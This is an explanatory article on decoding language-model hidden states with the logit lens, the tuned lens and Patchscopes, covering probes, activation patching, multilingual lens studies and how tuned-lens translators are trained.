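# Decoding hidden states with a model's own machinery: the logit lens, the tuned lens and Patchscopes

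## Hidden states, the output matrix and what it means to read a layer

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, for every token in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Tokens are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. At each layer, the network computes a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each token in the text. These vectors are called hidden states. People can't tell what the numbers stand for by looking at them, so researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, have devised ways to turn hidden states into words.

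Any procedure of this kind is a readout. Some readouts are built and trained for the purpose, while others reuse parts of the model under study: the logit lens applies the model's final matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer, the tuned lens puts a small trained map in front of that matrix, and Patchscopes inserts the hidden state into a second prompt and has a language model continue the text. When a readout produces a sensible word, we still need to find out whether the model's own later layers could recover that word from the same vector or whether the readout contributed it.

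### One token on its way through a transformer

Most current AI assistants use decoder-only transformers, which predict a next token at every position in the text. *Week 1*, a Northeastern University course page on interpretability, uses the example prompt "Miles Davis plays the". This section follows the prompt's last token, "the".

The network first looks the token up in an embedding matrix $W_E$ and gets a vector $h_0$. In small models this vector has hundreds of entries, in large ones up to tens of thousands. Then come the layers. Each one computes an update from the current state and adds it to that state:

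$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell).$$

The update $F_\ell$ has two parts. Attention fetches information from the hidden states of other tokens, and through it something about "Miles Davis" arrives at the position of "the". (Strictly, then, $F_\ell$ also depends on those other states; the usual shorthand leaves them out.) The second part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms each position separately. After $L$ layers the state is the original embedding plus everything that the layers have added:

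$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} F_\ell(h_\ell).$$

Three steps turn the vector $h_L$ into a prediction. First, a normalization (LayerNorm) rescales it. Then the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary token, maps the result to one score, or logit, for each token: $z = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_L)$. Finally, the softmax turns the scores into probabilities, $p(v) = e^{z_v} / \sum_u e^{z_u}$. In the example, "trumpet" has the highest probability.

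The running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself, and through which all layers exchange information by reading from it and adding to it. Whatever a layer writes stays there unless a later layer deletes it, so a hidden state can contain information that no later layer uses. The paper also explains that the entries of a hidden state can't be interpreted one by one, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would change all the entries but not the model's behaviour.

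A transformer with no layers has only an embedding matrix $W_E$ and an unembedding matrix $W_U$. Their product, $W_U W_E$, is a table of which token tends to follow which. This direct path also supplies such pairs in larger models, and Elhage and colleagues give "Barack" followed by "Obama" as an example. The unembedding therefore does not reverse the embedding. A hidden state starts as a description of the current token and ends as a prediction of the next one, and in the layers between it is some mixture of the two.

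For a readout at layer $\ell$ it helps to cut the network in two, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, do. The first part produces $h_\ell$. The second part, the downstream layers, takes it to the logits:

$$\mathcal{M}_{>\ell}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{\ell'=\ell}^{L-1} F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'})\Big).$$

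The model can "read" information in a hidden state exactly when $\mathcal{M}_{>\ell}$ can turn that information into a difference in the output.

Readouts are often compared by KL divergence and perplexity. The KL divergence, $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$, measures how far a distribution $q$ lies from a reference $p$, and is zero only when the two are identical. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gave to the actual next tokens. A model that always spread its probability evenly over ten tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of ten.

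### Probes, and what they learn by themselves

The older way to examine a layer is to train a probe, a separate classifier that predicts a chosen property from hidden states. Researchers collect states, label each one (as a noun or verb, for example), and fit a function such as $\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_\ell + b)$. If the probe then labels new states correctly, those states must contain some information about the property.

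Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a successful probe shows that the network represents grammar or only that the probe has learned grammar from its training labels. To test this, they trained probes on labels that the network cannot represent. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags and used that tag every time the word occurred, so a noun might always be labelled a past-tense verb. A probe can get these labels right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

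Hewitt and Liang ran this control task on hidden states from ELMo, a 2018 language model that predates today's transformers. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% accuracy on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags but only 71.2% on the random ones. They call the gap between the two scores selectivity, which was 4.5 points for the first probe and 26.0 for the second. The two probes were almost indistinguishable on the real tags, yet the more flexible one could have got most of its score there by memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy on the real tags.

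The choice of score can reverse a conclusion about the network. ELMo's first layer scores 0.6 points higher than its second on real part-of-speech tags but 5.4 points lower on selectivity.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts that probes need baselines but objects to control tasks, because real tags depend on context ("love" can be a noun or a verb) and the random tags in a control task never do. The ideal way to solve a control task is therefore to memorise each word's tag. A low control score shows that a probe isn't memorising words, but not whether it has learned how grammar depends on context in some other way.

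Even when a probe adds nothing of its own, its success doesn't show that the network uses the information it finds. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared networks whose training task required a linguistic property, such as the tense of a sentence, with networks whose task did not. Probes found the property about equally well in both, so a network may keep information that its task doesn't require.

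### Changing a state to see whether it matters

To learn whether a hidden state affects the output, one has to change it. Patching does this by replacing a hidden state during one run of the model with a state saved from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" as an example. The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal states, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one state with its saved counterpart, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the one for "Rome" falls, the state at that point carries information about the landmark that later layers use. Patching traces only what differs between the prompts. Both are in English, so it won't identify the parts of the network that handle English.

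The direction of the copy determines what the test shows. If the answer under study is "Rome", copying a Colosseum state into the Louvre run tests whether that state is sufficient to bring "Rome" back. Copying a Louvre state into the Colosseum run tests whether the Colosseum state it replaces was necessary. If either of two components can produce the answer alone, replacing one of them changes nothing, so a researcher who ran only the second test would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

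Ablation removes something instead of swapping it. One can set a state to zero, or to its average over many texts, or take out a single direction $w$, for instance the one that a linear probe uses:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w.$$

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) warns that replacing activations with zeros typically puts a network into a condition unlike anything in its training, so a drop in performance may come from that condition and not from the missing information. It considers states resampled from other real inputs the most principled replacement. Ablation can also understate a component's role, because other components sometimes compensate for its removal. Heimersheim and Nanda, citing the same paper, put this compensation at about 70% of the lost contribution. An ablation with no effect is therefore weak evidence that the model did not use the information.

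### Present, extractable, used

A model given the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" computes a hidden state at "Colosseum" in each layer. The prompt doesn't ask for the country, but someone might report that the state in some middle layer "contains Italy". That could mean any of the following.

- **Present:** some function of the state returns "Italy". Very little is needed for this. If the state identifies the landmark, a decoder with an atlas of its own can look up the country, even if the inspected model never learned where the Colosseum stands.
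- **Extractable:** the downstream layers of this particular model can turn the state into "Italy". One could test it by patching the state into a prompt that does ask for the country.
- **Used:** on this prompt, the information about the country changes the output. It may well not. The answer is "Rome", and the model might reach it by a route on which the country plays no part.

A similar division exists outside machine learning. In *Use and usability*, a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish three senses of "representation": information, usable information and information that the system does use. In their example, signals from the retina carry an object's identity, but it takes much further processing to make that identity explicit. They note that researchers commonly treat a format as usable if a linear decoder succeeds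 on it. In a language model, the part that reads the hidden state is $\mathcal{M}_{>\ell}$, which is far from linear and may ignore directions that a linear probe finds at once, so the probe's success gives only a guess about what $\mathcal{M}_{>\ell}$ can use.

*Encoded Early, Used Late* (Okamoto and Sarti, 2026) supports this with measurements from Llama-3.3-70B, an 80-layer model. The model played both speakers in conversations about research plans. The partner's level of expertise ranged from high-school student to professor, but the text never stated it. Linear probes identified this level best at layer 8, with an accuracy of 0.79 against 0.25 for chance, and fell to near chance by layer 40. Okamoto and Sarti then added the difference between two levels of expertise to the hidden state and measured how much of it reached the last layer, on a scale where 1 means full transfer. The effect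 was smallest at layer 8, where the probes were most accurate, rising from 0.01 there to 0.86 at layer 36.

These results come from one model and 28 synthetic dialogues. The measurement at the last layer relies on a probe, although a comparison of the final states without one placed the transition in the same region. The null result at layer 8 does not prove that later layers cannot read expertise there, because they can also draw on the partner's earlier words through attention, which could cancel the effect of an early change.

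*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions between what probes can decode and what affects the answer in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes easily read the count from the states at the objects' positions, but patching those states no longer affected the answer. In middle layers, patching them changed the answer even though probes recovered little of the count.

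A model can also fail to use information that is present in its final layer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked at trials in which a model had to retrieve one of roughly fifty candidate values and gave the wrong one. In 73.9% of these failures, a linear probe on the final layer's state still found the right value. Only the normalization and $W_U$ remained between that state and the output, so the model's own last step produced a wrong value from a state that a trained probe could decode correctly.

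### Why borrow the model's own parts

A probe uses weights trained outside the model and labels that somebody chose in advance. Goswami and Bompilwar (2024) object in *Lenses*, a course chapter on these methods, that its results may therefore not reflect how the model works on the task it was trained for. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ avoids both problems. Its rows were trained with the rest of the model to read the residual stream, which every layer adds to, and its labels are the model's entire vocabulary. If $W_U$ decodes a middle-layer state as "Rome", it does so without outside supervision, which is closer to "extractable" than anything a probe can show.

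Applying $W_U$ to a middle layer only approximates how the model uses that layer. The model itself never does this, and a readout that skips the updates between $h_\ell$ and the output can miss what those layers would have brought out. More decoding machinery can compensate, but it raises the same worry as probes do, that the decoder may learn something the model doesn't have. Belrose and colleagues try to limit this by training their map to match the model's own final distribution, without human labels, so the map has no incentive to learn more than the model has. A decoder that is itself a language model is a different case because it already has broad knowledge of its own.

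*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), covers most of the main readouts. The main readouts are as follows, ordered from the least added decoding power to the most.

1. The logit lens applies the final normalization and $W_U$ directly to $h_\ell$, with nothing trained.
2. A retained-block lens first runs the state through one or more of the model's last layers, again with nothing trained.
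3. The Jacobian lens multiplies the state by a matrix that records how small changes at layer $\ell$ move the final states, averaged over many prompts.
4. The tuned lens trains a translator for each layer, an affine map $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$ (a matrix and an offset), and places it before the normalization and $W_U$.
5. Patchscopes patches the state into an inspection prompt, a second text written to draw the information out, and lets a whole language model continue from there.
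6. A trained verbalizer is a language model with extra training in describing hidden states, or in answering questions about them.

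## Reading every layer through the output matrix: the logit lens

A transformer normally uses its unembedding $W_U$ only once, after the last layer. The pseudonymous author nostalgebraist applied it after every layer of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, and called the procedure the logit lens in a post on the forum LessWrong, *interpreting GPT* (2020). Researchers still use it in 2026, but with more caveats.

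### From the full forward pass to the lens

Belrose and colleagues derive the lens from the formula for the downstream layers, which adds all the remaining updates, $\sum_{\ell'=\ell}^{L-1} F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'})$, to $h_\ell$ before the normalization and the unembedding. Setting all of those updates to zero leaves

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U.$$

They write a hidden state as a row vector, with the matrix on its right, but the computation is the same as with $W_U$ on the left. A softmax turns the resulting logits into a latent prediction, a next-token distribution for layer $\ell$. After the last layer, the lens skips no updates, so it gives the model's actual output. One layer earlier it skips one update, and before the first layer of a 48-layer network it skips all 48.

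Training never required the model to stop at layer $\ell$, so $h_\ell$ may not be in a form that $W_U$ can decode, even though people often describe the result as what the model would predict if it stopped there. Replacing the missing updates with zero is also somewhat arbitrary. Belrose and colleagues point out that if the later layers add much the same vector to every state, the network may come to depend on it, and a state without that vector is unlike anything the final step received in training.

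### Rough guesses in GPT-2

The model in *interpreting GPT* had 1,558 million parameters, 48 layers, hidden states with 1,600 entries and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. nostalgebraist ran it on part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and printed the top token at each layer. The earliest layers often gave nonsense. The next layers gave words of the right part of speech or register, and by the middle of the network the guesses were often good, with later layers refining them. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", which later changed to the correct "oregressive". The readings converge on the model's output even when that output is wrong. After "model with 175", the early guess was "million" and the final one was a comma, although the abstract has "billion".

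GPT-2 embeds and unembeds tokens with the same matrix, so the lens turns a raw embedding more or less back into the input token. After the first layer, the input seemed to vanish, though nostalgebraist had expected it to fade slowly as the prediction emerged. The KL divergence between the final distribution and each layer's distribution dropped sharply there and then shrank smoothly. In the post, nostalgebraist concluded that even the first layer's result looked more like the final output than like the input, and speculated that GPT mostly "thinks in predictive space".

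One example didn't fit. In a text that uses the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, the model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word reached the top of the readings only in the very last layers. The network must have kept the word somewhere in order to copy it, but the top guesses didn't show where.

A commenter, Gurkenglas, pointed out a flaw in the argument about the vanishing input. KL divergence isn't a distance, because it changes when the two distributions are swapped and doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so it can't be used to show that a state jumps away from the input and then moves smoothly to the output. In an addendum, nostalgebraist measured the divergence from the input instead and tracked the input token's rank at each layer. The jump was still there but far smaller, and the input token often ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000. The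 network preserved "plasma" strikingly well at its first appearance. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers keep rare tokens so that later positions can copy them, but noted that "G" and "PT" weren't well preserved in the other passage, though they were also appearing for the first time.

### Why it works, and a case where it can't

nostalgebraist gives two reasons why the trick works at all. Each layer computes $x + f(x)$, so leaving a state unchanged is easy to learn, and states tend to stay in the same coordinate system unless there is some reason to switch. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty that grows with the sum of the squared weights. One change of size 1 costs 1 under such a penalty, while ten changes of size 0.1 cost only 0.1 altogether, so the network does better by altering a state a little at every layer.

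These are only tendencies. The post describes a hypothetical model that performs the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates the state at each layer before doing anything else. The states would still contain all the information, but the lens would return nonsense.

A two-dimensional example without normalization shows how. Let the output vectors be cat $(1,0)$, dog $(0,1)$ and sun $(-1,-1)$. A token's logit is the product of its output vector with the state, entry by entry and summed. Now take the state $(2,1)$ and the same state after a rotation by 90 degrees, $(-1,2)$:

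| State | Logits (cat, dog, sun) | cat | dog | sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(2,1)$ | 2, 1, −3 | 73% | 27% | 0.5% |
| $(-1,2)$ | −1, 2, −1 | 4.5% | 91% | 4.5% |

If a later layer rotates the state back, the model outputs "cat" with 73% probability, as it would have without the rotation. At the layers between the two rotations, the lens returns "dog" with a higher probability than it ever gives the right answer. A high probability therefore doesn't show that the lens suits the layer.

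The logit lens also misses information that doesn't affect the logits. If the states and output vectors in the same example had a third entry, and that entry were zero in all three output vectors, the states $(2,1,0)$ and $(2,1,5)$ would produce identical logits, although later layers could use the 5 for anything.

Normalization also affects the probabilities. Doubling $(2,1)$ to $(4,2)$ keeps its direction but raises the probability of "cat" from 73% to 88%. LayerNorm removes most of this effect by fixing the scale of the state. Implementations differ in how they handle this step. Barez and colleagues print the formula as $W_U h_\ell$, with no normalization, while nostalgebraist normalized the states but left out the learned rescaling that follows. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) normalizes only states that haven't just been normalized. Probabilities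 from two papers are comparable only if both papers normalized the states in the same way.

The logit lens assumes that middle layers share the output's coordinate system. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) calls this assumption "basis alignment" and describes it as the method's primary limitation. The assumption often holds for the residual stream, but holds less reliably for vectors inside the attention and MLP blocks or in models whose states rotate strongly from layer to layer.

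### Other model families, and a measurable bias

The logit lens worked less well outside GPT-2. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that it extracted little from the GPT-Neo models and tried a variant that keeps the last block. Even with that variant, Belrose and colleagues (2023) got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. BLOOM and OPT 125M also gave implausible outputs. In more than half of their layers, the top token was often the input token itself, which almost never happened in GPT-2. So the same procedure can return the current token in one model and a guess at the next token in another. These results show that the lens can work on one model family and fail on another, but the models are old, so we can't infer from them how any current model behaves.

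Belrose and colleagues also measured the lens's bias, a problem that can remain even when the readings look sensible. Over all positions in a large sample of text, the lens at layer $\ell$ gives a token $v$ an average probability $\bar q_\ell(v)$, and the final layer gives it an average probability $\bar p(v)$. The lens is unbiased if the two averages agree for every token in the vocabulary. The size of the bias is the KL divergence between them, $D_{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, \bar q_\ell)$, in bits.

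For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's bias was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. A bias of four bits means that the lens gives tokens, on average, a sixteenth of the probability the final layer gives them. This average is a geometric mean, weighted by how often the final layer predicts each token. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, although the second is 75 times larger than the first, which is from the same family. A low bias wouldn't prove much, however, since a lens that ignored the text and always returned the final layer's average token frequencies would have a bias of zero.

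The bias complicates the popular description of these readings as a belief about the next token that the model revises layer by layer. A rational forecaster's estimates can rise or fall on a given text, but they can't drift in a predictable direction. Suppose the lens at layer 20 gives "the" an average probability of 1%, while the final layer gives it 5%. A forecaster who knew about this gap would raise the estimate at once. Otherwise, someone could exploit the gap by paying one cent, the lens's estimate, for tickets that pay a dollar whenever "the" comes next. If the final layer's average is right, each ticket is worth five cents on average. (Philosophers call a set of bets that exploits incoherent beliefs a Dutch book.) A rising curve for "the" may therefore show only that the lens's bias shrinks with depth, not that the model has found new evidence.

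A trained translator in front of $W_U$ reduces this bias, but researchers avoid using one for some questions. The best-known of these questions is about language.

### Do multilingual models work in English?

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) applied the lens to Llama-2, a family of open models whose training text was 89.7% English. A typical prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by a fifth French word for the model to translate, such as "fleur" ("flower"). They chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English, so they could compare the probabilities of the Chinese word and its English translation at every layer.

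In the 80-layer version, neither word had noticeable probability in layers 1 to 40. The entropy of the distribution, which measures how evenly it spreads over the vocabulary, was about 14 bits in those layers, close to the maximum of 15. The English word was more probable in layers 41 to 70, and the Chinese word in the last ten. The smaller versions showed the same sequence, both when translating and when filling a gap in a Chinese sentence. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probabilities of the Chinese and English tokens rose together. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the vocabulary contributes to the English stage. All of their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 13% of the Russian ones, and this stage seems weaker in languages that have their own tokens.

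They chose the logit lens over the tuned lens because the tuned lens's translators learn to map every state to the model's final prediction, which was in Chinese, and this would have removed the signal they were looking for.

The obvious interpretation is that Llama-2 translates into English, does its work there and translates back. Wendler and colleagues don't accept it in that form, because of a second measurement. They compared each state $h$ with the output vectors $u_t$ of all $v$ tokens, and divided the result by the same quantity for the output vectors among themselves:

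$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_t \cos^2(h,u_t)}{\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_{s,t}\cos^2(u_s,u_t)}.$$

They call $E$ token energy. It measures how much of a state points in directions that affect the logits. It stayed around 20% until layer 70, then rose to about 30% as the Chinese word took over. Like the third entry in the toy example, most of a middle-layer state therefore barely affects the logits, though later layers may well use it. Wendler and colleagues propose that these layers represent concepts, which belong to no language but lie closer to English output vectors because the model saw so much English in training. If so, the lens would return "flower" even if the model never formed the English word.

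The lens can't distinguish an English word from a concept close to one, because both produce the same logits. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) uses patching instead. In one experiment on the 32-layer Llama 2 7B, the correct answer was "book" in Italian for the source prompt and "lemon" in Chinese for the target prompt. The researchers copied the last token's state from the source run into the target run, one layer at a time. When they patched at layer 11 or earlier, the model still answered "lemon" in Chinese. From layer 12 it answered "lemon" in Italian, and from about layer 16 it answered "book" in Italian. The state therefore determines the output language at an earlier layer than the word. In Wendler and colleagues' lens readings of the same model, English tokens become more probable only in the second half of the layers. When the lens returns an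 English word there, the state probably already determines that the answer will be in Chinese, but the top token doesn't show this.

In a second experiment, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for one concept over several input languages and patched the average into a translation prompt. The model translated the concept better from this average than from a single language's state. They take this as evidence that the model represents concepts independently of language. The result is evidence against the idea that states stay tied to the input language, since averaging such states should produce a useless mixture. It is weaker evidence against the English hypothesis, because if the model had converted every input to the same English-like code, averaging those codes would work just as well.

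Part of the English that the lens returns may come from the output matrix itself. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) compared the lens with a probe that classifies states by language. The probe gave less probability to English and more to the language of the task, especially between 50% and 75% of the way through the network, where the pivot to English is supposed to happen. The paper attributes the gap to a stronger English bias in the output matrix. The probe isn't necessarily right where the two disagree, because a state can lie near one language's cluster and still decode into another language's tokens. But English output from the lens doesn't by itself establish that the state is English.

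How strongly a model routes through English also depends on its training. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) found the strongest routing in Gemma-2-27b, the least multilingual model it tested, and less in Aya-23-35B. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) included models trained mostly on languages other than English. According to a later summary of this work, Japanese models alternate between English and Japanese depending on the target language.

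### Latin script as the new suspect

Work from 2026 has partly moved the question from language to script. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) had models transliterate words (write them in another script). When Llama-2-13B converts the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the script of Hindi, the lens returns the Latin pieces "ka", "adu" and "va" in the upper layers before the Devanagari characters appear. The researchers counted cases where a romanized piece was the top token with a probability above 0.1, and found them at noticeable rates in all five models they examined.

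They then intervened on the model to test what controls the script. For each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they took the difference between the average state for romanized text and the average state for the same text in its native script. Adding this difference to the states during generation flipped the output script and largely kept the meaning. They also traced the choice of script to individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention. Patching five late heads at every generated token turned Latin output into Devanagari on all 70 test prompts. Patching only the top three of these, or five random heads, had no effect. When they set the ten most important heads to zero on native-script prompts, 20% of the outputs switched to Latin.

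These experiments show that a few late heads control whether the model outputs non-Latin script, and suggest that Latin is the fallback. They don't show that the Latin pieces are a step on the way to the Devanagari ones. Testing that would require removing "ka" from the middle layers and checking whether the Devanagari output gets worse.

*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) comes closer to checking the lens itself by running the lens and patching on the same prompts. In translation from English into Norwegian Nynorsk, the lens probability of Latin-script tokens stayed near 0.50 up to layer 15 and reached 0.94 by layer 19. The probability of English function words, such as articles, rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. With Russian as the target, the probability of Cyrillic tokens stayed below 0.10 until layer 23 and then jumped to 0.38. Patching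 mostly placed the transitions at the same layers. The paper concludes that the model first defaults to English and Latin script and shifts to other targets later. The agreement between the two methods is stronger evidence than either curve alone, because the bias of $W_U$ doesn't explain why patching would find the same layers.

The lens can only name tokens in the model's vocabulary, and adding a second method doesn't remove that limit. Llama-3's tokenizer splits Devanagari characters into byte-level pieces, so Gurgurov and colleagues used Llama-2-13B instead to get a readable example. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a study of Japanese, couldn't separate Japanese from Chinese because the two share many characters, so it only reported English versus everything else. On that coarse measure, Qwen-3 shifted to English at an earlier layer than two models adapted to Japanese.

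### How researchers qualify the lens in 2026

Several recent papers use the logit lens but acknowledge its limits. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* describes its readings as "suggestive rather than causal evidence". Gurgurov and colleagues treat their readings as a sign of what one can decode, and use only the last ten layers because readings from earlier layers can be poorly calibrated. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) uses the standard lens, acknowledges that it can be brittle, and lists this choice among its limitations. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such tools for non-experts, warns that later layers may overwrite a top-ranked token and that information the model uses may never rank at the top.

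*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) supports the second warning with measurements of function vectors, which are directions that make a model perform a task such as naming antonyms. Nadaf subtracted the average state on plain prompts from the average state on prompts with worked examples, and added the difference to the model's states on new plain prompts. In 10 of the 72 combinations of 12 tasks and 6 models, the added vector made the model succeed even though the lens did not show the correct answer at any layer of the ordinary run. The reverse, a readable answer without successful steering, occurred in 3. Steering worked best at layers 2 to 8, while answers became readable only around layers 28 to 32.

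Some of that gap comes from the comparison. The lens was applied to states from runs without the added vector, and those states may not have contained the answer yet. Nadaf therefore also read the states after steering. In Mistral models the readings changed a great deal. In Llama and Gemma models they hardly changed on these tasks, even though the steering worked. There the vector seems to supply an instruction for later layers rather than a word, and $W_U$ has no row for an instruction. Kongmanee (2025), in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, concludes more generally that a poor lens score doesn't mean the answer is missing from the layer.

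Late changes in the lens's readings also need careful interpretation. Datta and colleagues asked models how often a letter occurs in a word. Linear probes recovered the count from the word's last token with over 80% accuracy at most layers, but the models' answers were close to random guessing. The researchers used the lens to track the probability of the model's wrong answer minus that of the right one, and this difference grew in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer raised the model's habitual answer, "1", by about 30%. They conclude that late components suppress the correct count.

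There are two reasons for caution. Datta and colleagues used only cases that the model got wrong, so the gap had to be positive at the end. Also, Belrose and colleagues found that the statistics of hidden states often change sharply at the final layer, so part of the apparent suppression could be an error in the lens's readings of earlier layers. Patching gave some independent support, as one head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B made the correct answer less likely, but Datta and colleagues describe the traces in the patching results as less precise.

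The lens did better in *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026), which studied small transformers trained to follow a chain of relations from one entity to the next. These models run the same three layers repeatedly. In one of the two designs, the number of passes grows with the length of the input, so the output step has to work after different numbers of passes during training. That probably keeps the states in a readable format, which ordinary transformer training doesn't require. At the position where the model gives its answer, the lens returned the correct intermediate entity after every pass, even on chains longer than any in training.

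Liang and colleagues then replaced the state at that position with one from a different chain. If the lens had decoded the state correctly, the model should apply the original chain's next relation to the other chain's entity. It did so with high accuracy.

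## Training a small map for each layer: the tuned lens

The logit lens sets the updates from all later layers to zero and assumes that a middle layer uses the same coordinates as the last one. Belrose and colleagues replaced the zero with a trainable offset and the assumption of shared coordinates with a trainable matrix. Each layer has its own offset and matrix, which together form that layer's translator in the tuned lens.

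### First an offset, then a matrix

The later layers may add much the same vector to every state, and the logit lens leaves that vector out. The first change was therefore to put a constant back:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}^{\mathrm{debiased}}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Belrose and colleagues learn the offset $b_\ell$ through training, though one could instead set it to the measured average of the missing updates. Either way, the offset is the same for every text, so it can correct a constant error but not one that varies between prompts.

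An offset isn't enough if a layer rotates its states. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the logit lens decodes the rotated state $(-1,2)$ as "dog", although the model goes on to output "cat". Adding $(3,-1)$ would repair this one state and spoil others. A matrix can undo the rotation for all of them:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-1\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix},$$

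and "cat" gets its 73% back. With a matrix $A_\ell$ for each layer, the full formula is

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Real networks aren't known to rotate their states this neatly, but Belrose and colleagues found two mismatches between layers that a matrix can address. One comes from outlier dimensions, a few entries that vary far more than the rest and appear in only some layers. In Pythia 12B, two appear at layer 4. LayerNorm divides a state by the spread of its entries, so a single huge entry shrinks all the others. If an outlier is present at layer $\ell$ but absent at the final layer, or the reverse, the unembedding receives a state with the wrong proportions.

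The other mismatch is gradual. A covariance matrix records how much each entry varies across texts and which entries vary together. Belrose and colleagues compared two layers by treating their covariance matrices as long lists of numbers and taking the cosine between them, which ignores overall size. Even without the outlier dimensions, the similarity fell steadily as the layers got further apart. They call this representational drift and take it to mean that different layers may represent the same feature differently. But covariances also change when a layer writes new information, and a matrix applied to an earlier state can't supply information that isn't there yet.

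### Fitting the translators

The model processes ordinary text, and its own final distribution $p$ is the target for each layer's latent prediction $q_\ell$:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\ell)\big].$$

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction even when that prediction is wrong. If the model would continue "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Milan", the loss is lowest when the lens at every layer also predicts "Milan". This is also why Barez and colleagues say that the tuned lens mainly shows what the model is likely to predict, not what it is computing at a given layer.

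Each translator starts at $A_\ell = I$ and $b_\ell = 0$, which makes it identical to the logit lens. The released code computes $x + (Wx + b)$, as *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) notes, so $W$ stores only the difference from the identity and begins at zero. The weight decay of $10^{-3}$ therefore pulls a translator towards the logit lens rather than towards a map that erases the state. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which trained translators for models of 360 million to 3 billion parameters, used the starting point as a control, since readings from untrained translators have to match the logit lens.

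Belrose and colleagues trained the translators for 250 steps of $2^{18}$ tokens each, about 66 million tokens in all, while keeping the model frozen. They used stochastic gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate that fell linearly from 1.0. A machine with eight A40 graphics cards can train the translators for all layers in under an hour. Where possible, the text came from the validation set of the model's own pretraining data. The choice of text matters because a translator is fitted to the hidden states that the training text produces. For this reason, *Indic-TunedLens* (2026) trains on Indian languages, after earlier work had concentrated on English.

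Hidden states in Pythia 12B have 5,120 entries, so each translator has $5120^2 + 5120$ parameters, or about 26 million. The translators for all 36 layers have about 940 million in total, or 8% of the model's parameter count. Training a separate unembedding for each layer would require about ten times as many parameters, since Pythia's vocabulary has roughly 50,000 tokens. Belrose and colleagues found that training these unembeddings also took more steps and larger batches, and often ended with a worse perplexity.

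### Lower perplexity, lower bias

On held-out text, the tuned lens had a lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth in the Pythia models and in GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest model in the study. Its perplexity also varied less between independently trained models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave plausible predictions well before layer 21, where the logit lens's output first becomes readable. For BLOOM 560M, Belrose and colleagues tested both lenses with and without the model's last layer, and the translators helped in both cases.

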